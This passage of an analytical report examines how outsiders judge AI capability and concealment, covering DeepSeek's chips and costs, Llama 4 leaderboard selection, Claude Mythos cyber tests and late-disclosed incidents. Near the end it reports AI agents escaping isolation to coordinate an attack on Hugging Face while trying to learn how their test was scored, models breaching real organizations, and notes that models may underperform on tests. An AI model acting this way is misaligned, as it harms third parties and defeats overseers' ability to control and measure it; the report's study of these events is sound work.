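Jason Ross Arnold, who argued that a state facing sabotage would gain by understating its AI, also doubts that rivals could measure its real progress. Writing in AI Frontiers, he criticizes the MAIM deterrence proposal for relying too heavily on compute, chips and data centers as signs of progress. He thinks new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from less data could matter as much. If Washington watched only hardware, it might see China stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush toward superintelligence and prepare an attack. It might also fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory had found a much better model design.

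The possible error is large. According to Epoch AI estimates in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early 2025 study from a Washington think tank, developers' computing resources were growing 4.6-fold a year, while better algorithms and model designs tripled what they could do with a given amount of compute. The two effects multiply:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency.

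An observer who counted a rival's chips perfectly but assumed its algorithms were a year older than they were would underestimate its effective compute by a factor of three.

Arnold's main example is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. It performed about as well in mathematics as a leading American model, at a much lower reported cost, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

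The example supports him less than it seems to. By mid-2022 DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the best available. Only four other companies in China had that many, so hardware records would have singled it out. DeepSeek had also described some of its main methods in a May 2024 paper on an earlier model. CSIS concludes that DeepSeek's efficiency gains continued an established trend and were surprising because a Chinese laboratory had achieved them. American officials therefore overlooked evidence about both the chips and the algorithms. If DeepSeek had kept its methods secret, the chips would have been the only evidence.

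Hendrycks and Khoja expect poor visibility in any race to superintelligence and accept that this makes conflict more likely. But they point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to bury easily, and that security at most laboratories is lax enough for a well-resourced state to obtain their information. A rival can learn from the hardware where to look, but not how far the work has advanced. The point about lax security is a better answer to Arnold, because a state that can read a laboratory's code doesn't need to infer progress from its chips. But Arnold expects Chinese laboratories to be harder to penetrate than American ones, and a race would give both sides reason to tighten security. Spies who monitor a rival's methods can also steal them, so the rival may treat the monitoring as an attack.

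Compute still limits what a developer can do. In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. He had an interest in seeing the bans lifted, but DeepSeek later struggled to serve its users, which suggests that the shortage was real.

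### What DeepSeek reported about V3 and R1

DeepSeek published its figures for V3 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), where it said it had trained the model on Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with the first American export rules, and sales to China were legal until October 2023. DeepSeek first published R1's cost in a September 2025 article in *Nature*. The article's January version had not included the cost, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

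| | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | 512 H800s |
| Chip-hours | 2,788,000 | 147,000 |
| Cost at an assumed $2 per chip-hour | $5.576 million | $294,000 |
| Left out | Earlier research and test runs | V3 itself, which DeepSeek used as the starting point, and preparatory work on A100s |

The dollar amounts are hypothetical rental costs, since High-Flyer had built its own data centers. DeepSeek stated what the V3 figure excluded directly after giving it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called it deceptive to price a model by its final training run. CSIS agreed that the final run is a poor measure of cost, but said that DeepSeek had not deceived anyone, because it had made clear what the figure covered.

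Other developers count costs in a similar way. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an openly documented American model, notes that developers often report training cost as a single dollar figure. Its own estimate of $2.75 million also leaves out research that could have extended the work. Leaving out research is therefore weak evidence of an intent to mislead, though DeepSeek did emphasize how low its number was.

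The V3 figure could leave out a great deal. SemiAnalysis, citing unnamed industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. If all 50,000 chips had been as fast as an H800, they could have completed V3's reported training in about 56 hours. The H20s are slower, but the final run would still have used only a small part of the company's computing capacity.

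The $294,000 training cost that DeepSeek reported for R1 was even easier to misread, because it covers only the post-training of V3, a model the company already had. News reports compared it with a 2023 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training his company's foundational models had cost much more than $100 million. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reported that outside estimates for V3 ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

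### Checking the claims about V3 and R1

The two cost claims are internally consistent. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longest stage of training ran on 512 chips for about 198 hours, which matches the 101,000 chip-hours in the cost table, but a company inventing its figures would also make them add up.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours of training, close to the 2.8 million reported. The estimate depends on the model's size, which anyone can confirm from the published weights, and on the amount of training text, which only DeepSeek knows. Because the H100 and H800 calculate at about the same speed, the estimate supports the reported hours but doesn't show which chip DeepSeek used.

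The model's design is better evidence of which chips DeepSeek used. The technology analyst Ben Thompson noted that many of the company's innovations suit chips with slow connections. For example, its engineers wrote software that let chips keep calculating while they exchanged data. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to do this. CSIS considers this strong evidence that DeepSeek used many H800s, but not that it used only H800s. If SemiAnalysis is right that the company also had 10,000 H100s, which were never legal to sell to China, it could still have trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

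In January 2025, some commentators claimed that DeepSeek had fabricated its results as Chinese propaganda. They were wrong, since American university researchers then reproduced some of the results and American companies began adapting the methods. Nvidia later confirmed that it had delivered the H800 chips used for R1 before their export was banned. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, but a false statement about a restricted export would have been risky.

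Whether DeepSeek also used H100s in this period is still disputed. Chinese news reports claimed that it had trained R1 on them. Researchers can now detect traces of a chip's generation in a model's weights, but the Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* explains that the H800, H100 and H200 leave the same trace. V3's weights match that group, which is consistent with both DeepSeek's account and its critics'.

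### Copying from other models

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models by training on their outputs. CSIS found the evidence quite strong because early DeepSeek models often said they were ChatGPT when users asked what they were. But DeepSeek acknowledged in its R1 paper that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A model could learn to call itself ChatGPT from such pages without any deliberate copying. Testers could check how strong this evidence is by asking other companies' models the same question.

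DeepSeek has issued two narrow denials. In the R1 paper, it denied intentionally adding text from OpenAI's models during one late phase of pre-training. It also told the referees of the Nature article that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Neither denial covers the non-reasoning examples that R1 inherited from V3's post-training.

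Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, couldn't rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that the method probably didn't need them. That makes R1's performance easier to explain without copying, though DeepSeek could have copied anyway.

The American companies have since made more specific allegations, which the US House Select Committee on the CCP collected in a 2026 report. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its safeguards to extract reasoning outputs. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. R1's post-training used about 805,000 worked examples, so about 5 percent of those exchanges would have been enough to supply that many.

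OpenAI and Anthropic have the exchanges in their own logs. They also compete with DeepSeek and would benefit if Congress punished it. A neutral examiner could compare the logs with DeepSeek's training data, but neither side has publicly agreed to this.

### The trace in V4's weights

The official who told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek was using barred Blackwell chips also expected the company to remove the technical signs of their use. But DeepSeek published V4's weights, and in November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported finding evidence of Blackwell chips in them. His findings are in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

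The method relies on the random numbers that developers fill a model with before training. The chips generate these numbers with a standard algorithm, and their arrangement depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Blackwell chips sold as the B200 or B300 have 148 cores, and those sold as the GB200 or GB300 have 152. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the original arrangement. DePue's group recovered these traces and searched for the combination of chip and starting settings that would reproduce them.

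DeepSeek's V4-Flash matched the chips with 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched those with 152. Four recent models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group also matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched the Hopper generation. The researchers reproduced two of the matches on physical Blackwell chips, one of them for V4-Flash. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* reports that they also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. A method with a 12 percent error rate would get all 24 right only about one time in twenty.

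The trace identifies the chips that created the starting numbers, but DeepSeek could in principle have trained the model on different chips. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst was 25 percent sure that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Blackwell chips. If 90 percent of models trained on Blackwell chips and 5 percent of other models would carry the trace, the likelihood ratio is 18. Finding the trace should then make the analyst about 86 percent sure.

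The trace cannot show where the chips were. Some Chinese companies work remotely in data centers in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia may sell Blackwell chips (Mahadik, *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*). According to the House committee, ByteDance was reportedly having about 36,000 of them installed there. American officials also worried that Chinese companies had exploited a gap in the rules to buy Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). The official who spoke in February said DeepSeek's chips were in Inner Mongolia, but a model trained in Malaysia would carry the same trace as one trained there. If the analyst thought the two places equally likely, the probability that DeepSeek used barred chips inside China would be about 43 percent.

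Chip quantities don't settle the matter either. DePue's group estimated that five of the Chinese training runs needed a total of about 12,000 Blackwell chips, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. That equals about 30,000 H100s, less than 5 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China. ByteDance's site in Malaysia alone would have three times as many Blackwell chips as the five runs needed.

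The trace is the kind of overlooked incongruity that Whaley expected to find, and it was in material that DeepSeek itself had released. Similar traces may be harder to find in future models, because developers who have read DePue's report can easily create their starting numbers on a different chip. The method also needs published weights, and most leading American companies don't publish theirs.

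### DeepSeek and the four checklists

The same company made a detailed claim about V3's chips and no claim about V4's, so the checklists give different results for each.

| Checklist | V3 and R1: low cost on H800s | V4: no mention of chips |
|---|---|---|
| MOM: motive | Credit for efficiency, and a reason to hide any H100s | A reason to hide barred chips and protect suppliers |
| MOM: opportunity and means | DeepSeek controlled the account of its training | The same, but it also released the weights |
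| MOM: risk | Nvidia or researchers repeating the work could expose a lie | Little, as long as nobody could read the chips from the weights |
| POP | Its earlier papers described its methods in detail | The first R1 paper had left out chips and cost; American companies alleged fraudulent accounts |
| MOSES | DeepSeek's own statements, against unnamed industry sources | Unnamed officials and press reports, then the weights |
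| EVE | Hours fit standard formulas; design suits slow connections | A missing detail, and a trace of Blackwell chips |

DeepSeek had reason to hide barred chips in both cases, so motive hardly distinguishes them, but the answers under EVE do. The evidence supports most of what the company claimed about V3, whereas for V4 it supports the accusation that the company used chips it did not name. On the public evidence, V4 is a case of denial, because DeepSeek withheld true information about the chips but did not publish a false account of them.

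The accusers' evidence needs the same scrutiny. The House committee presented the official's statement to Reuters as confirmation of an earlier report in The Information about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips. If both came from the same source inside the government, they count as one report. The committee also wanted Congress to pass stricter export laws. DePue's finding is more useful to an assessor because anyone with the published weights and suitable chips can check it.

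### Explanations for a strong, cheap model

Four explanations have competed since R1 appeared, and more than one can be true.

| Explanation | Public evidence | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient engineering | Other researchers reproduced some results | An outside team trains a comparable model from the published method and counts the chip-hours |
| Selective accounting | The cost figures leave out research and, for R1, the base model | An auditor compares the figures with a full log of the company's computing jobs |
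| Concealed chips | Blackwell trace in V4; unnamed sources for H100s | Serial numbers and delivery records in Inner Mongolia, or rental contracts abroad |
| Copying other models' outputs | American companies' account records | A neutral examiner compares those records with the training data |

The reported training cost of DeepSeek's V3 was low mainly because the model was designed to be economical and the figure counted only one successful run, and these reasons are enough to explain it. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* concluded that DeepSeek had not escaped the usual relationship between a model's size and its training cost. Concealed H100s would change the estimate of DeepSeek's total resources but would not make the V3 figure false.

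Concealed chips and copying matter more for V4, but they have different implications for the company's future. Export controls could slow a company that relies on barred chips. A company that relies on distillation would struggle to surpass the models it learns from, but could keep following them closely with fewer chips. An assessor who treats every strong Chinese model as a product of smuggling would overestimate what tighter controls could achieve. The tests in the table mostly require records that DeepSeek or its accusers hold, and the company has little reason to release its own while it might face penalties.

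### What tests of a released model can show

Testing is the most direct way to judge capability, because it doesn't depend on how the developer got its results. Testers can do more with a published model such as V4 than with one available only through an online service. They can run it on their own machines, try to train away its safeguards and examine its weights. If the model solves a hard problem that it could not have seen before, the developer has at least that capability, whatever chips the developer used.

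Scores on public benchmarks are weaker evidence, as DeepSeek acknowledged for R1. The company searched its training data for word sequences that matched test questions and removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. But the search could not find paraphrased questions, so benchmarks published before 2024 may have overstated R1's ability. DeepSeek also took the scores of OpenAI's o1 from official reports, because it had trouble getting access to that model from mainland China. R1 slightly outscored o1 in a mathematics competition, 79.8 to 79.2, but did much worse on short factual questions, 30.1 to 47.0. The second result suggests that DeepSeek did not choose every benchmark to make R1 look good. CAISI's private software test avoided the problem of leaked questions, and that was the test on which V4 Pro fell well behind.

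Test scores also don't show how widely a developer can use its model. After R1 became popular, DeepSeek had outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought it far more likely that the company lacked computing capacity. A country with an excellent model but few chips could run far fewer copies than a rival with many chips, which would matter if it wanted to automate research or search for weaknesses in networks. Assessors therefore need to estimate compute even when they have tested the model.

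A model may perform below its ability during a test. Even if it doesn't, the test measures only the model that the developer hands over.

### Why a lag between countries measures releases

CAISI's eight-month estimate of V4 Pro's lag and DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months both compare models that outsiders could use. The same limit applies to broad measures of ability such as Epoch AI's and to the cyber tests of Britain's AI Security Institute, unless developers hand over unreleased models. If companies hold models back for different lengths of time, a comparison of releases will misstate the real gap:

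measured lag = real lag + Chinese release delay − American release delay.

The release delay is the time from when a model reaches a given ability inside a company to when outsiders can test it. The table shows how the same measured eight-month lag could arise.

| Chinese release delay | American release delay | Real lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 months |
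| 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |

A Chinese developer that keeps its best model to itself will look further behind than it is when assessors compare released models. A government that wanted to play down its progress to avoid sabotage could do so this way without publishing a false score. American companies also use models internally before release, so the measured lag could just as easily be too small. An assessor can say that the best released Chinese model trails the best released American one by eight months on particular tests, but can't say the same about the two countries without knowing how long developers in each hold models before release.

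A large amount of computing left over after subtracting what a company's released models needed from its estimated total is weak evidence of a withheld model. If SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 chips is right, DeepSeek-V3's reported training would account for less than 1 percent of a year's capacity. But an honest company also spends most of its computing on failed experiments, research and serving customers, so a large remainder is about as likely without a secret model as with one. To tell the two cases apart, an assessor would need to know which jobs the chips had run.

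## How AI companies have withheld or overstated, and how it came out

An assessor needs a company's internal records to learn which jobs its chips have run, and companies rarely volunteer them. Some have come out after employees talked, outsiders noticed something odd or prosecutors demanded files. These cases provide the history needed for the POP checklist. The companies that American authorities have accused of faking AI products were mostly small. Developers of frontier models have more often presented true results selectively or disclosed bad news late, so a shopping app's fraud is weak evidence about how often a leading laboratory lies.

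### False claims to use AI

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of investments, brought its first cases over false claims about AI in March 2024. According to the SEC (2024), the Toronto investment firm Delphia claimed between 2019 and 2023 that its AI learned from clients' data to predict which companies were about to succeed, but it did not have such AI. Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm, falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and both settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC found that the statements were false, but the cases did not establish that anyone meant to deceive.

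The case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, is more serious. Nate promised that its AI would buy a product from any online shop after a single tap, choosing the size, entering the address and completing the order. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), the AI completed effectively none of the purchases by itself. Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center placed the orders by hand, while Saniger raised more than $40 million from investors, partly through his claims about AI.

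Saniger allegedly restricted access to an internal dashboard that showed the true automation rate and said the figure was a trade secret, a reason an honest company might also have given. *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports further allegations that Nate processed investors' orders first to make the app seem smooth, and that Saniger claimed a success rate of 93 to 97 percent. Human buyers can also complete nearly every order, so a high success rate was not evidence of automation. Investors who tried the app were relying on a channel the company controlled. They would have learned more by asking for the dashboard, or by ordering under other names and comparing how long the orders took.

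The Information reported in 2022 that Nate used human labor (Morris, 2025, *A tech CEO has been charged with fraud*). Nate collapsed about a year later, and prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025. He pleaded not guilty. As of June 2026, no court had tested the allegations, and his was the first case over AI claims headed for trial rather than a settlement.

The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising technology company, pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. The SEC alleged that Kubient had told investors, without data to support the claim, that its AI software prevented about 300 percent more advertising fraud than competing products. Prosecutors called the crime an accounting fraud, so the plea is stronger evidence that he meant to deceive people about the company's accounts than about its AI.

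Quinn Emanuel compares these cases with older ones, such as Theranos, a blood-testing company that ran most samples on modified commercial machines while promoting its own device. In Whaley's terms, the companies were mimicking a working technology. An investigator can look for the workers, machines and payments that the hidden substitute needs and the official story doesn't explain. It is much easier to determine whether a product uses AI at all than to determine how capable a frontier model is.

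### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, ranks models by having users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised a high Arena score of 1417. The launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, credited the score to an "experimental chat version".

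Researchers soon noticed that this was not the model Meta had released. They found the difference in Meta's own documentation, according to an account by the journalist Kylie Robison quoted in Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to please human voters. LMArena ranked the released version below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. A social media post embedded in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

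Meta's launch sentence was accurate, but readers would naturally have assumed the score was for the model Meta released. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). His remark is the best public evidence of intent, but it is less direct than it looks because he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving after a falling-out with the company.

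The Arena's rules made selective reporting easy. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2 million votes and found that the Arena let a few large companies test many versions in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before Llama 4 came out. The team disclosed that many of its members worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the Arena. They also found the practice because they were competitors. In November 2024 they noticed that voters saw Cohere's model less often than rival models, asked the organizers why, and learned of the private tests.

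Choosing the best of many scores raises the published figure even if every version is equally good, because each score contains some luck. For n equally good versions,

expected published score = true score + σ × m(n),

where σ is the typical random error in one score and m(n) is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. The table assumes an error of 10 points.

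| Versions tested in private | m(n) | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | about 8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | about 15 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | about 20 points |

A model that leads another by 20 points on the Arena's scale wins about 53 percent of votes against it, so luck of this kind can reorder closely ranked models but not make a weak one the leader. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is real, but users benefit only when the company releases the version that earned the score. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every private score and suggest a limit of three versions at a time.

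### Testing a warning about Claude Mythos Preview

The earlier dispute over whether developers' danger warnings are advertising has now had a fairly good test. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and reported a large improvement in its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, an effort to repair important software, and committed up to $100 million in credits to it.

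Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where an attacker must complete 32 steps that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

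These results came from easier conditions than a real attacker would face. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could break into well-defended systems. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment.

In May AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah 2026). With only ten attempts, two equally capable versions would differ this much on The Last Ones, in the newer one's favor, about 18 percent of the time. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could do was doubling every 4.7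 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI found Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both well ahead of this trend, though it was unclear whether this was a single jump or a new trend.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure skill at building exploits, or attacks that use a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found that sceptics who had judged the two models nearly equal were relying on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview.

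Anthropic's claim about finding flaws is less certain. In May, 21 large organizations recorded 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 average. But Epoch AI points out that Project Glasswing also paid for extensive searching, so older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

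There is weaker support for the claim that Mythos sped up AI progress overall. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest a new, faster trend, but Epoch AI's did not show one as of August 2026. The charge of hype does not hold for the main warning, which named an ability that outsiders could test and cost Anthropic some sales, though the publicity may have made up for part of that. Still, as with the accurate Soviet exercise announcements before 1968, one honest warning is weak evidence that the next will be honest.

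The two AISI evaluations also show how an official test can understate a model's capabilities even when no one lies. By Epoch AI's account, Anthropic's partners received the stronger version on April 7, so AISI's April results seem to describe a weaker version than the one those partners already had. An assessor publishing a score should record exactly which version it tested and ask the developer whether a stronger one is in use.

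### Incidents that outsiders learned of late

Late disclosure can mean that a company hid an incident or that it didn't know about it. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but didn't tell the public, because executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer information. The New York Times revealed the incident in July 2024, citing people familiar with it. The executives evidently chose to keep it private, which makes it denial as defined here, but their explanation may well have been sincere.

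According to OpenAI's incident report, Hugging Face was attacked from July 11 to 13, 2026, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents (AI systems that take actions on their own) had probably done it. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on July 16. Nothing in this sequence suggests that OpenAI meant to hide anything, but it shows that a developer can be a poor source on its own models even when it is honest.

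Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured security tests, some of which dated back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package made by one of the models had run on 15 systems. Whether Anthropic withheld this for three months depends on when its staff first noticed it. An assessor would want to know when the first alert reached a person, which is in the company's logs but rarely in a public statement.

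### Models that stay inside the company

Developers sometimes reveal an unreleased model by publishing its work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that the public could not use (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had announced the model's most prominent result, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. IFP warns that automated AI research could widen the gap between what companies use internally and what everyone else can use.

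This kind of disclosure is unusually easy to check. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, so an assessor can confirm those results without access to the model. OpenAI acknowledged that the other manuscripts might contain errors. A proof's correctness does not show who wrote it, so after the Nate case an assessor should also ask how much mathematicians helped, how many problems the model failed on and how much computing each success took. Answering those questions would require OpenAI's records.

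OpenAI published the theorems voluntarily, so their release is not evidence that it meant to conceal its capabilities. The release does confirm that a ranking of public models can miss the best one. It also fits the expectation that companies advertise impressive abilities and hide their methods, since OpenAI did not publish how it trained the model.

### How the cases came to light

| Case | What outsiders learned | Who brought it out | Intent to mislead |
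|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions | The firms lacked the AI they advertised | SEC | Not established; settled without admission |
| Kubient | Its claimed results had no data behind them, according to the SEC | SEC and prosecutors | Admitted for accounting fraud |
| Nate | People placed the orders | Press, then prosecutors | Alleged and denied |
| Llama 4 Maverick | The ranked version was not the released one | Outside researchers and LMArena | Suggested by a senior former insider |
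| Private Arena tests | Some companies could discard low scores | A competitor | Not established |
| OpenAI messaging breach | A hacker had read internal discussions | Press, through insiders | Silence deliberate; deception not shown |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's agents were responsible | The victim, then OpenAI | No evidence |
| Anthropic test breaches | Models entered three real organizations | Anthropic | Unknown |

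People with direct access revealed almost everything in the table. They included regulators with legal powers, insiders, a victim and a competitor who had used the same service. Llama 4 was the only case that outsiders exposed mainly by reading a company's published statements closely, and Meta had stated the essential fact in its own documentation.

Like the well-known intelligence failures, these cases can't show how often deception occurs, and they come from very different businesses. An assessor judging a frontier developer should give most weight to what that developer did before in similar circumstances. Meta's record includes one tailored leaderboard entry, which is a reason to ask which version of a model earned each score it publishes, but not a reason to suppose that it would hide a data center.

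### What changes when the subject is a company

A government can imprison people who reveal its secrets, while a company mostly has to rely on contracts and loyalty, and its staff often move to rivals. If each person who knows a secret has an independent 0.2 percent chance of revealing it in a year, a secret known to 10 people has about a 2 percent chance of coming out that year, and one known to 300 people has about a 45 percent chance. Nate's alleged secret depended on hundreds of contractors, whereas a decision to give a testing institute the weaker of two models might involve a dozen people.

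The same arithmetic makes silence some evidence against a deception. Suppose 300 people would know of a deception and none has spoken in three years. If the deception existed, the chance of that silence would be about 17 percent, so an assessor who began 25 percent sure of it should fall to about 5 percent. This holds only if staff feel free to speak. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. Where such agreements exist, each person is less likely to speak, so silence is weaker evidence.

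Courts and regulators can also compel a company to hand over records, which makes its intent easier to prove than a foreign government's. Prosecutors in the Nate case could cite what Saniger told employees about the dashboard. Intelligence analysts studying Iraq had no comparable way to read its internal instructions. But legal inquiries usually follow some other warning and take years. The Nate indictment came almost three years after the press report, long enough for several generations of AI models to come out.

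Penalties change the answer to the MOM question about risk. A company that expected a false claim to bring in $5 million of extra business would gain from making it even if exposure were certain, provided the only penalty were a fine the size of Delphia's. A founder who faces prison has much more to lose, and so does a large developer whose customers and staff care about its reputation.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of securities law's main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements, though a half-truth can. Because denial is therefore often legal where deception is not, a company that wants to hide something safely has reason to say nothing, as DeepSeek did about V4's chips, instead of publishing a tailored account.

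All these channels weaken when a government shares the company's interest in secrecy. A court is unlikely to order a developer to reveal a program that its own government wants hidden, and an employee who speaks may be breaking secrecy laws. For such a program, an assessor has to rely on the methods used to assess states.

### The rules at the end of 2026

Several governments have written laws that require AI developers to report some of the kinds of information companies have withheld. These laws differ in what developers must report and whom they protect.

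| Place | Status in December 2026 | Reporting of incidents | False statements | Staff who speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force since January 2026 | To the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Bans materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk; fines of up to $1 million | Protects staff who work on critical safety risks |
| New York | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Left to general labor law |
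| Illinois | General whistleblower law, broader since January 2025 | None under this law | None under this law | Protects employees who report a substantial danger to the public in good faith |
| European Union | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Serious incidents, without undue delay, for the riskiest models | Fines of up to 3 percent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the regulator | Protected since August 2026 |

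California's law comes closest to a rule against deception about AI risk. It applies whether a developer exaggerates or understates a danger, but it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, so an enforcer would again need evidence about what the company knew. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market, so they largely don't apply to a model that never leaves the company. But the European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, which is closer to inspection than receiving summaries.

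The Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported under California law, probably because the law defines a critical safety incident mostly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. IFP wants Congress to pass laws on incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A national rule could require companies to report any unauthorized access to someone else's systems, even if no one was hurt. An assessor could then infer more from a company's silence, since an honest company would have had to report such an incident.

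### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work within AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could answer questions that kept coming up in these cases, including which version of a model an institute had tested and when staff first noticed an incident.

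The investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests what outside evaluators might find. METR examined the agents' behavior and reasoning and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face could see that it had been attacked, but it could hardly have learned this aim from its own logs. However, METR investigated only after the attack, and an evaluator that depends on a company for records can miss whatever the company leaves out.

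Access also does little for the public if the evaluator can't disclose what it knows. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to much of the material. Epoch AI's contract kept it from disclosing this until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on the test in December 2024, and Epoch AI later said it should have been more open. An embedded evaluator would need a contract that lets it report when the company refuses a request and publish its findings without the company's approval, except for trade secrets and details that would help attackers.

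## What an international assessment body can say about suspected concealment

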